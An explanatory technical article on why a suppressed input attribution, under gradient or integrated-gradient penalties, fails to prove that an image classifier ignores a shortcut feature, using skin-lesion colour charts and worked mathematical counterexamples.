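# Why a suppressed input attribution does not prove that a model ignores the feature

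## What does an attribution penalty ask of a model, and what is ignoring a feature?

An attribution penalty is a term that developers add to a neural network's training loss to discourage the network from using part of its input. The attribution of an input feature is a score for how much that feature contributed to the output on one example. Developers mark a feature that the model should not use, and the penalty grows with that feature's attribution. Most marked features are shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. Training with such a penalty often leaves the marked feature with an attribution near zero. How strongly this shows that the model ignores the feature depends on what the penalty measures and what "ignoring" means, though people often treat it as proof.

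The usual illustration is a skin cancer classifier. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of skin lesion photographs, some of which show an elliptical coloured patch near the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, identify the patches as colour calibration charts and report them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A network can therefore classify many benign images correctly without using the lesion. They trained a network of a standard design, VGG16, and it partly relied on this shortcut. When they pasted patches into malignant test images, its sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions it labels malignant) fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The shortcut may not account for the whole fall, since the sensitivity of a second network, which they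 trained on images with the patches painted over, also fell, from 0.839 to 0.512. Painting the patches out of benign test images pushed 21.1% of them over the threshold into the malignant class; for most of the others, the rest of the image was enough for a benign label. In a clinic, a chart may appear beside a malignant lesion, because whoever takes the photograph does not yet know the diagnosis.

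Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested an attribution penalty on the same archive in *Interpretations are Useful*. After training, they drew attribution heatmaps over correctly classified test images and found less attribution on the patches. They wrote in the caption that the network "correctly captures that the patch is not relevant for classification". This is a claim about the classifier, whereas the heatmaps show attributions on particular images.

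### Input gradients and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat a network as a function $F$ that turns $n$ input numbers $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ into an output between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a lesion is benign. An attribution of the output at $x$ is then a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, with $a_i$ the contribution of $x_i$. The simplest choice for $a_i$ is the input gradient,

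$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ moves a very small distance from its present value and all other inputs stay where they are. In an image, $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel, and a patch has as many gradients as it has such values.

Integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black one. The formula is

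$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The integral averages the input gradient along that line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the difference between $x_i$ and its baseline value. The integrated gradients of all features sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

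### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the input gradient into the training loss. On training example $n$, a network with weights $\theta$ gives class $k$ the probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$. Let $s_n$ be the sum of the log-probabilities $\log \hat{y}_{nk}$ over all classes. With $d$ numbering the input features and $i$ the weights, training minimises

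$$L = \sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^{2} +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first sum is the label loss, which is ordinary cross-entropy. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the sum is small when the network gives the correct labels a high probability. The last sum is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The middle sum is the attribution penalty. The mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 where feature $d$ is marked on example $n$ and 0 elsewhere. For each marked feature, the penalty takes the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to that feature, squares it and adds it to the total. Unmarked features and examples without a mask add nothing.

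Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant features but do not try to enlarge those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient far from the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes), and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They penalise the gradients of log-probabilities, which worked best in their experiments. The gradient of the probability is large near the boundary and shrinks with distance from it, while the gradient of the log-probability stays more even within each class's region. Summing the log-probabilities over all classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

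The sum has a side effect that is easy to work out for two classes. If the network computes a score $z$ and predicts $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for one class and $1-p$ for the other, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\bigl[\log p + \log(1-p)\bigr] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}.$$

At $p = 1/2$ the right-hand side is zero however strongly the score depends on $x_d$. An image on which the network is exactly undecided therefore incurs no penalty, even though a small change to the patch could determine the predicted class. Few training images will have $p$ at exactly $1/2$ once the network has fitted its labels, so this gap in the penalty is narrow.

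The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the label loss. Ross and colleagues advise against choosing it by accuracy on validation data, because that data may contain the same misleading feature as the training set. They recommend raising it until the label loss and the penalty are of similar size, which meant $\lambda_1 = 1000$ in most of their experiments. With a much larger value, the label loss no longer influenced training, and the network did no better than guessing.

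Later methods use the same form of penalty with a different attribution. Rieger and colleagues use contextual decomposition, which splits the network's output into a part due to a chosen group of pixels and a remainder. This avoids differentiating a gradient during training. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) gives the common form as the squared attribution inside the mask, summed over the training examples only.

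The masks come from people or from rules. Ross and colleagues intend domain experts to provide them, and not every example needs one. On a toy set of small colour images, about 1,000 masks (5% of the data) made the network switch from one rule to another, and 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. Where no expert knows what to mark, they train a model, mark the features with the largest gradients, train again, and let an expert choose among the resulting models. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares interactive systems in which a user inspects the model's explanation and marks what is wrong with it. Rieger and colleagues used a rule for the ISIC patches. An algorithm cut each image into segments, and they marked those whose average colour differed substantially from a typical Caucasian skin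 tone. Nauta and colleagues reused these masks and found that some did not cover the whole patch, so the penalty does not apply to the uncovered pixels.

Ross and colleagues argue for penalising a feature instead of deleting it because masks can be imprecise, even when people draw them, and a soft penalty does less damage than a hard removal. But *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that removing known spurious correlations from the data is simpler and more effective, and that penalising wrong reasons does not necessarily teach a model the right ones. The disagreement depends on Ross and colleagues' stated premise that constraining a model's explanations should bring its behaviour into line if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully.

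### Four meanings of "the model ignores the feature"

The sense of "ignoring a feature" closest to the loss is local insensitivity at the training points, meaning that very small changes to the marked feature leave the output on each training image unchanged. A penalty of exactly zero establishes this, apart from the undecided images just described, and a penalty near zero establishes it approximately. That is enough for some purposes, such as confirming that the optimiser reduced the penalty or that faint noise in the chart's colour will not disturb predictions on the training images. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) himself names locality as a limitation of gradient methods.

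Invariance concerns changes of any size within a stated range. Let $x_S$ be the marked features, $x_{\text{rest}}$ the other inputs and $R$ a range of values for $x_S$. The function $F$ is invariant to the marked features over $R$ if

$$F(v, x_{\text{rest}}) = F(v', x_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{for all } v, v' \in R$$

and for every $x_{\text{rest}}$ of interest. For the lesion classifier, $R$ should contain at least bare skin and charts of every colour, and the other inputs should include malignant lesions. This is the claim a clinic needs, since a chart enters or leaves the picture whole. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the matching test, in which an analyst alters a property that should be irrelevant and checks whether the predictor behaves differently. Heo and colleagues criticise attribution penalties on this ground. Suppressing the attribution on individual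 examples, they argue, need not remove the shortcut over the whole range of inputs.

How wide to make $R$ depends partly on the data manifold, the low-dimensional set of inputs near which real data lie. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and nearly every combination of them looks like static and is therefore off-manifold. Requiring invariance to every possible setting of the patch pixels would cover many images that no camera will produce, so a hospital could reasonably require invariance to a smaller set of settings.

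A model can be invariant to the marked pixels and still use the information they carry. Suppose the clinics that placed charts beside lesions also used a warmer lamp. The tint of the skin would then be a proxy for the chart, because a network could partly infer from it whether a chart was present. The network could still favour "benign" under that lamp even if no change to the patch affected its output. Ruling this out requires the further claim that the model does not use the same information from other inputs. This claim matters most for fairness, where deleting a person's sex from the data achieves little if occupation and first name remain. It also matters when the model is used where the proxy is no longer correlated with the label.

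*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formalises part of this claim. Let $Z$ be the property that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the whole input as it would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$, except with probability zero. Changing $Z$ also changes everything in the input that $Z$ influences, as a reviewer's mood affects the wording of a whole review. The definition therefore covers proxies that $Z$ produces, but not the lamp, because chart and lamp both come from the clinic and neither causes the other. Veitch and colleagues show that counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness when $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex or race. It then implies that predictions are independent of the attribute, either overall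 or among people with the same true label, depending on the causal structure of the data.

The remaining claim is that the hidden layers contain no trace of the feature. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the model's hidden activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output). If the probe succeeds, the feature is decodable from those activations. The claim matters when somebody will reuse the hidden layers under a new output layer, or when the activations must not reveal a private attribute. It can be too strict a standard for judging a finished classifier's decisions, because a network may carry information that never affects its output.

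The penalty in Rieger and colleagues' ISIC experiment could hardly have removed the patch from the network's internal representations, because they froze the early layers of a pre-trained VGG16 and trained only the final fully connected layers. Nauta and colleagues froze the same layers, and their unpenalised classifier responded to the patch, so the frozen layers must pass on information about it, whatever penalty is applied to the later layers. Even penalties on hidden layers may leave the feature in place. *BiasFlow* (2026) brings the average activations of images with and without an attribute closer together, but states that this is not guaranteed to erase the attribute. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that when training penalises the direction in activation space that encodes a feature, the model learns to encode the feature in other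 directions.

The four claims cannot be ranked from weak to strong. Suppose a marked feature $u$ and another input $w$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, $w$ is a fair coin toss independent of $u$, and the network passes on only the product $uw$. The output is then statistically independent of $u$, and a probe that reads the product cannot recover $u$, but flipping $u$ still flips every output. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves more generally that counterfactual invariance implies certain conditional independences, but that those independences do not bound how far a predictor is from being invariant.

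### The implication runs one way

If $F$ does not depend on $x_i$, the input gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is zero at every input. Integrated gradients integrates this gradient, so $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is also zero for every baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues require zero attribution in this case as an axiom for attribution methods, which they call Sensitivity(b). A single non-zero gradient or integrated gradient therefore proves that the output depends on the feature somewhere.

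A zero input gradient at one point does not prove that a model ignores the feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ back to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients handle this case correctly. With a baseline of 0, the average gradient along the path to $x=2$ is $1/2$ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1.

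Integrated gradients fail in other cases. The function $f(x) = x(2-x)$ equals 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=2$, so by completeness the integrated gradient between those points is zero, even though the function rises to 1 halfway. The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ also makes the attribution zero for any feature that equals its baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore receives an integrated gradient of zero no matter how the network uses it. Such pixels are a practical concern in the ISIC archive, where Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches and then identified the dark corners of the photographs as a probable further shortcut.

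## How can the gradient vanish at every training point while the output still depends on the feature?

The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a zero gradient at one input even though its output depends on the feature. An attribution penalty pushes the gradient towards zero at every training example where the feature is marked. But these examples are separate points, however many there are, and the penalty does not limit the gradient between them.

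### A step between two training values

Take a model with two inputs,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.25) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.75),$$

where $x_1$ is a legitimate feature and $x_2$ is marked. In the skin images, $x_1$ could summarise how benign the lesion looks and $x_2$ could be the strength of the coloured patch, with 0 for bare skin and 1 for a full chart. Suppose that $x_2$ is 0 or 1 in every training image and that the developer marks it in all of them.

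Below $x_2 = 0.25$ both ReLU terms are zero, so the output does not change with $x_2$. Between 0.25 and 0.75 the first term rises with slope 1 while the second is still zero. Above 0.75 the two slopes cancel, so the output is constant again.

| $x_2$ | $f$ | $\partial f/\partial x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (training value) | $x_1$ | 0 |
| 0.5 | $x_1 + 0.25$ | 1 |
| 1 (training value) | $x_1 + 0.5$ | 0 |

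The penalty is zero on the training data, whatever its weight $\lambda_1$, but changing $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.5. If the classifier labels a lesion benign when $f$ exceeds 0.6, it labels a lesion with $x_1 = 0.3$ malignant on bare skin ($f = 0.3$) and benign beside a chart ($f = 0.8$). Penalising the derivatives of the log-probabilities instead of the derivative of $f$ makes no difference, since they are multiples of it.

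The problem remains however many values $x_2$ takes in the training data. Let $g$ be any differentiable model that uses $x_2$, and let $v_1 < \dots < v_m$ be the values of $x_2$ that occur in training. Choose a smooth staircase function $s$ that is flat around each $v_j$ and satisfies $s(v_j) = v_j$, and define $h(x_1, x_2) = g(x_1, s(x_2))$. Then $h$ has the same output as $g$ on every training example, and therefore the same label loss. Its derivative with respect to $x_2$ contains the factor $s'(x_2)$, which is zero at every $v_j$, so the penalty is zero even though $h$ still uses the shortcut as much as $g$ does.

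*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes a similar argument about gradients as explanations. If a class of functions allows very high variation, one can change a function's gradient at a single input by altering the function only near that input, without changing its output at any sample point. The gradient then gives no information about the function's global behaviour. However, gradients are informative for polynomials of bounded degree with bounded coefficients.

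If $f$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ in $x_2$ for a fixed $x_1$, zero gradients at $k$ different values of $x_2$ prove that $f$ does not depend on $x_2$ along that line, because the derivative has at most $k-1$ zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Zero gradients at the training values 0 and 1 would therefore rule out a quadratic dependence but not a cubic one. For instance, $0.5\,(3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3)$ rises from 0 to 0.5 between those values and has zero slope at both.

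In the ISIC experiments the penalty constrains the model even less, because Rieger and colleagues' masks are meant to mark the patch only in images that have one. Images without a patch then add nothing to the penalty, so the gradient at $x_2 = 0$ can take any value. A ramp that starts rising at $x_2 = 0$ and levels off before $x_2 = 1$ is enough to keep the shortcut.

### When a zero gradient does prove invariance

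The change in output between two values of the marked feature is the integral of the gradient between them:

$$f(x_1, b) - f(x_1, a) = \int_a^b \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}(x_1, t)\, dt .$$

In the two-ReLU example, the integral from 0 to 1 covers a stretch of length 0.5 where the slope is 1. The gradient's values at the two ends don't affect the integral. If the gradient is zero along the whole segment, the output cannot change. Invariance over the range $[a, b]$ requires this for every $x_1$ of interest. When many features are marked, such as all the pixels of a patch, the same reasoning applies to any path within the range that joins one setting of those pixels to another.

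The formula requires a function without jumps, such as a ReLU network. It fails for a model that first rounds $x_2$ to 0 or 1. The model's gradient with respect to $x_2$ is then zero wherever it exists, yet the output can jump at the rounding threshold.

Statisticians have a measure that covers the space between the data points. They integrate the squared derivative over the entire input space, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this quantity as the basis of derivative-based global sensitivity measures. In the two-ReLU example, with $x_2$ spread evenly over $[0, 1]$, it equals 0.5, whereas the average over the training points is 0. For a fixed $x_1$ it also limits the possible change, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

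$$\bigl(f(x_1,b) - f(x_1,a)\bigr)^2 \le (b-a)\int_a^b \Bigl(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}(x_1,t)\Bigr)^2 dt .$$

Estimating the integral requires gradients at inputs outside the training set, and random sampling can miss a narrow step. If the whole rise of 0.5 happens within a band of width 0.01, a hundred uniform random samples of $x_2$ will all miss it more than a third of the time.

### How curvature limits the change

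A zero gradient at one point does restrict a smooth function nearby. Suppose that the second derivative of $f$ in $x_2$ never exceeds $H$ in size. If the slope is zero at the starting point, then at distance $t$ it can be at most $Ht$. Adding up these slopes over a step of length $d$ gives

$$|f(x_1, x_2 + d) - f(x_1, x_2)| \le \int_0^d Ht\, dt = \frac{H d^2}{2}.$$

If the initial slope is at most $\varepsilon$ in magnitude rather than exactly zero, the bound on the change in output becomes $\varepsilon d + Hd^2/2$. If the slope is zero at both ends of a gap of length $D$, the outputs at the two ends differ by at most $HD^2/4$, because the slope must return to zero by the far end.

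The cubic function above has $H = 3$, so a step of 0.1 from $x_2 = 0$ can change it by at most 0.015. The actual change is 0.014. Between $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, where the slope is zero at both ends, the bound is 0.75 and the actual change is 0.5. The bound does not apply to the two-ReLU function, which has no finite $H$ because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $x_2 = 0.25$.

The bound is useful only for faint changes. For example, if a chart covers 5,000 colour values and changes each by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the images with and without it are about 35 apart, and $d^2/2$ is 625. The bound then guarantees that the chart changes the output by less than 0.1 only if the curvature along the line between the two images stays below 0.00016. An attribution penalty does not enforce this limit, so some other part of training has to keep the function smooth.

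### Why the penalty needs smoothing

Heo and colleagues argue that gradient penalties work globally only in combination with strong smoothing. Their Theorem 1 concerns a regression with two inputs, of which the second is marked. In place of a neural network they use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is then combined with observations. Its kernel

$$k(x, \tilde{x}) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\Bigr)$$

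sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The length scale $\theta_i$ is roughly the distance along input $i$ over which the function changes appreciably, so long length scales mean smooth functions. Heo and colleagues give $\theta_1^{-2}$ and $\theta_2^{-2}$ the same Gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose average is $\alpha/\beta$. The observations are the training labels and, in addition, a derivative of exactly zero in $x_2$ at every training point. This corresponds to a gradient penalty that has succeeded completely.

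The theorem states that the fitted function satisfies

$$f(x + [0,\delta]^T) - f(x) \ge \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\bigl(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a term with the same order of growth as the expression in brackets. Heo and colleagues conclude that a function robust to changes in $x_2$ requires a very small $\alpha/\beta$. Since both inputs share one Gamma distribution, the function then becomes very smooth in the legitimate feature as well.

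The proof in the appendix supports less than the formula suggests. It assumes that the distance along $x_2$ from $x$ to every training point is much larger than $\delta$, so it does not cover small steps that begin at a training point, where the zero slope somewhat limits the change in output. It also multiplies inequalities by weights computed from the observations, which is valid only if the weights are non-negative, and it treats those weights as constants when averaging over length scales, although they depend on the length scales. The theorem does not state either condition. Its lower bound on the signed difference also does not show that the output changes, because the bound may be negative. The bound cannot be positive everywhere, because the appendix's formula for $f$ tends to zero far from the training data while the expression in brackets keeps growing.

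A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion about smoothness. For a fixed length scale $\theta_2$, the second derivative in $x_2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}/\theta_2^2$ under this Gaussian process, before conditioning on any labels. If the slope at a point is set to zero, the change in the function over a small step $d$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{3}\,d^2/(2\theta_2^2)$. This has the same form as the curvature bound, with a typical curvature in place of the maximum. The average of $1/\theta_2^2$ is $\alpha/\beta$.

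Heo and colleagues consider the objection that one could smooth the network's response to the marked input alone. They reply that deep networks have no parameters specific to one input dimension, so in practice one can only smooth the network as a whole. This is largely right for convolutional networks, because the same weights process every part of the image and the patch appears in different places. But a fully connected network has separate first-layer weights for each input. If the marked feature is always the same column of a table, a developer can shrink that column's weights or set them to zero.

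#### The cost of a step under weight decay

A companion result by Heo and colleagues deals with networks that have one hidden layer of ReLU units,

$$f(x) = \sum_j \beta_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j\Bigr).$$

Here $\beta_j$ is an output weight and no longer the Gamma parameter. The paper states that if the marked gradients are exactly zero at the training points, a change $\Delta x$ in the marked features moves the output by an amount of order $(\|\beta\|^2 + \|w\|^2)\,\|\Delta x\|$. This is only an upper limit, because the derivation ends with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Large weights need not produce a large change. For example, two identical hidden units with output weights $c$ and $-c$ cancel at every input, however large $c$ is. The result does explain why weight decay helps, since weight decay penalises the same sum of squares.

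The effect of weight decay on such a network is easy to calculate if it leaves out the biases $b_j$. A unit that contributes a slope $a$ needs $\beta_j w_j = a$, so the smallest possible value of $\beta_j^2 + w_j^2$ is $2|a|$. Suppose that the network reduces its label loss by raising its output by 0.5 between $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. Without an attribution penalty, one unit with slope 0.5 is enough and adds 1 to the sum of squared weights. If the gradient has to be zero at both ends, the network needs two units, each with a slope slightly above 0.5 in magnitude, and they add slightly more than 2. The attribution penalty therefore roughly doubles the weight-decay penalty on the shortcut. Weight decay removes the shortcut only if it is strong enough for this weight-decay penalty to exceed the reduction in label loss from the shortcut. The same weight decay also acts on the weights that process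 $x_1$.

#### The two-dimensional demonstration

Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, with the marked feature on the vertical axis. A classifier that ignores this feature has vertical decision boundaries. With the gradient penalty and no smoothing, the boundary was nearly vertical at all the training points but curved between them, so moving a point straight up or down could change its class. When they set the smoothing coefficient to 1, the boundary straightened. When they trained on perturbed values of the marked feature, the boundary was a pair of nearly vertical lines even without smoothing. The experiment used one small dataset and two smoothing strengths. It shows that ordinary training can produce a function like the two-ReLU example, but not how often this happens in large networks.

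Smoothing also appears to weaken the use of legitimate features. Heo and colleagues built images in which one half shows a handwritten digit and the other half is a coloured decoy that reveals the label. With the gradient penalty, the median size of the gradient over the decoy was 0.0023, and its median ratio to the gradient over the digit was 0.26. A network they trained with guaranteed bounds over a range of decoy values had a much larger decoy gradient of 6.7, but a ratio of only 0.05. The penalised network therefore looks far less sensitive to the decoy in absolute terms, but it is about five times more sensitive to it relative to the digit. They think over-smoothing is the likely reason, because the penalty also reduced the gradients over the digit.

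*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves that smoothing costs fit for kernel ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of kernel functions while keeping it small. When the developer penalises the gradient with respect to all inputs, the error on the training data strictly increases with the strength $\kappa$ of the penalty. For kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, the fit retains a component of frequency $\omega$ in the proportion

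$$s(\omega) = \frac{\hat{k}(\omega)}{\hat{k}(\omega) + \lambda + \kappa\|\omega\|^2},$$

where $\hat{k}(\omega)$ is the strength of that frequency in the kernel and $\lambda$ is the ordinary regularisation. The term $\kappa\|\omega\|^2$ hits rapid variation hardest. It therefore suppresses sharp steps in the marked feature, together with any fine detail that the classifier needs from the lesion. How serious the loss is depends on the task. If the legitimate features predict the label through a gentle curve, strong smoothing may do little harm.

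*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) examines whether gradients fitted at training points carry over to new inputs. In Sobolev training, a model learns target gradients as well as target values. An attribution penalty is similar, with a target gradient of zero for the marked features. The models in the paper have a fixed random hidden layer and trainable output weights. When they had too few parameters to fit the training data exactly, training on gradients improved their gradient predictions at new inputs, whatever the strength of regularisation. When they had enough parameters, training on gradients made these predictions worse if regularisation was weak, even when the targets contained no noise. The best gradient predictions came with regularisation so strong that the output weights were close to zero. Image classifiers, unlike these models,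 learn their hidden layers, but they too usually have enough parameters to fit their training data exactly.

### Does penalising integrated gradients repair this?

Integrated gradients average the gradient over a path, so a penalty on them also depends on the gradient at inputs between the training values. In the two-ReLU example, on the path from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to a training example $(x_1, 1)$, the gradient in $x_2$ is 1 where $x_2$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half of the path, and 0 elsewhere. The integrated gradient is therefore $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, the full effect of the marked feature, and the penalty is no longer zero.

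Training examples with $x_2 = 0$ are at the baseline and still contribute nothing, but the examples with $x_2 = 1$ compensate for this. When the feature is dark corners and the baseline is black, there are no such examples to compensate.

Effects can also cancel along the path, as they did for $x(2-x)$. For $f = \sin(2\pi x_2)$ and an example at $x_2 = 1$, the integrated gradient is

$$\int_0^1 2\pi\cos(2\pi\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sin(2\pi) - \sin(0) = 0,$$

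although the output runs between $-1$ and $1$ on the way. The plain gradient is $2\pi$ at both ends, so in this case a gradient penalty would respond to the dependence and a penalty on integrated gradients would not. Whether the failure matters depends on the range over which the model should be invariant. It is harmless if a chart is always either fully present or absent, and harmful if a chart can be faded or half in shadow. Using both penalties does not close the gap, because $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \cos 2\pi x_2)$ has zero gradients and zero integrated gradients at 0 and 1 and still reaches 1 halfway between them.

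Integrated gradients can miss a dependence even when nothing cancels. The path moves all inputs at once, so it need not pass through the image that differs from the example only in the marked feature. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight path $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so it receives the whole attribution of 1 and $x_2$ receives 0. The plain gradient in $x_2$ is also zero at this input. But setting $x_2$ to 0 while $x_1$ stays at 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley–Shubik method assigns $1/2$ to each input because it averages over the orders in which the inputs can switch from baseline to actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer, but an attribution of zero is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the output would change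 without $x_2$.

Heo and colleagues report only one direct comparison, on the digits with decoys. Penalising integrated gradients gave a worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the digit that the model classified worst) of 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for the gradient penalty. The experiment does not establish why, and the cause may be the optimisation rather than any of these failures.

### An impossibility theorem for complete and linear attributions

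*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that other attribution methods share these failures. Its theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients have both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on the same averaging over orders as Shapley–Shubik.

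The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. It concerns questions about behaviour near an example, such as whether the output changes when the feature moves within a small interval. Suppose that an analyst answers such a question by applying any rule to the attributions. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule reports a change when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it reports none when there is none, each for the least favourable model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

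$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

An analyst who ignores the attributions and reports a change at random with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1-p$, and so does equally well.

Two models with a single input can have the same attribution even if only one of them changes its output near the example. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the example is 1. One model is flat between 0.9 and 1.1 and the other is steep there, but their outputs match at 0 and at 1. By completeness, the attribution equals the difference between those two outputs, so it is the same for both models. A rule that uses only the attribution to decide whether the output changes on the interval must therefore treat the models alike. If it reports a change with probability $p$ for the steep model, it falsely reports one with probability $p$ for the flat model. Richness matters because it allows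 the slope near 1 to vary while the outputs at 0 and 1 stay fixed. This is impossible among linear functions, where the attribution equals the slope.

The theorem applies to any path from baseline to example, since Sundararajan and colleagues note that all attributions that integrate gradients along a path are complete and linear. A corollary extends the result to deciding whether a model relies on a spurious feature. But the theorem describes the worst case over a class of models and does not estimate how often attributions mislead on networks that people actually train. Completeness also still guarantees that if the example and the baseline differ only in the marked feature, an attribution of zero proves that the output is the same at both.

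The plain input gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently small steps the gradient correctly describes local behaviour, while integrated gradients and SHAP can fail to do so. If the gradient is $g \neq 0$ and the curvature is at most $H$, any step shorter than $2|g|/H$ changes the output in the direction that the gradient predicts. Replacing bare skin with a chart is usually a much larger step. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a more direct approach, which is to evaluate the model repeatedly at changed inputs and compare the outputs.

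## Can training satisfy the penalty without changing what the model relies on?

An attribution penalty can be small even if the output is steep at the training images. Developers usually penalise a number related to the slope of the score that decides the class, rather than the slope itself, and training can shrink that number without reducing the slope.

### Which gradient does the penalty use?

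Take the two-class network again, with its score $z$ (also called a logit) and its probability $p$ that a lesion is benign. Let the label $y$ be 1 for a benign lesion and 0 for a malignant one, and let $\ell$ be the cross-entropy loss on one image. Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_d} = p(1-p)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_d} = (p-y)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d},$$

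while the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of $z$. If $z$ has a slope of 4 in the marked feature, a benign image gives these values:

| Quantity differentiated | Gradient at $p = 0.5$ | Gradient at $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit $z$ | 4 | 4 |
| Probability $p$ | 1 | 0.04 |
| Loss $\ell$ | −2 | −0.04 |
| Summed log-probabilities | 0 | −3.92 |

A penalty on the loss gradient almost disappears on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently. When $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the squared loss gradient falls from 0.16 to 0.0016, although the slope of $z$ is still 4. Ordinary training already raises $p$ on benign images, because that lowers the label loss. If the slope stays at 4 while a chart fades from full strength (1) to nothing (0), $z$ falls by 4 and $p$ drops from 0.99 to 0.64. With the same slope, adding a full-strength chart to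 a lesion image raises $p$ from 0.12 to 0.88, which changes the predicted class.

The summed log-probabilities that Ross and colleagues penalise avoid this problem because their gradient barely shrinks on confident images. The log-probability of the predicted class alone gave comparable results in their experiments, but its gradient can shrink with confidence. When the prediction is correct, this log-probability is the loss with its sign reversed, so its gradient shrinks just as the loss gradient does.

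With three or more classes, however, the terms of the sum can cancel even on confident images. For $K$ classes with logits $f_k$ and probabilities $p_k$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log p_k = \sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_d} - K\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_d}.$$

Suppose three classes have logits 6, 0 and 0, and their slopes in the marked feature are 0, 4 and −4. The slopes add up to zero. They also add up to zero when weighted by probability, because the second and third classes are equally likely, so the penalty on this image is zero. Yet raising the feature by 2 lifts the second logit to 8 and changes the prediction.

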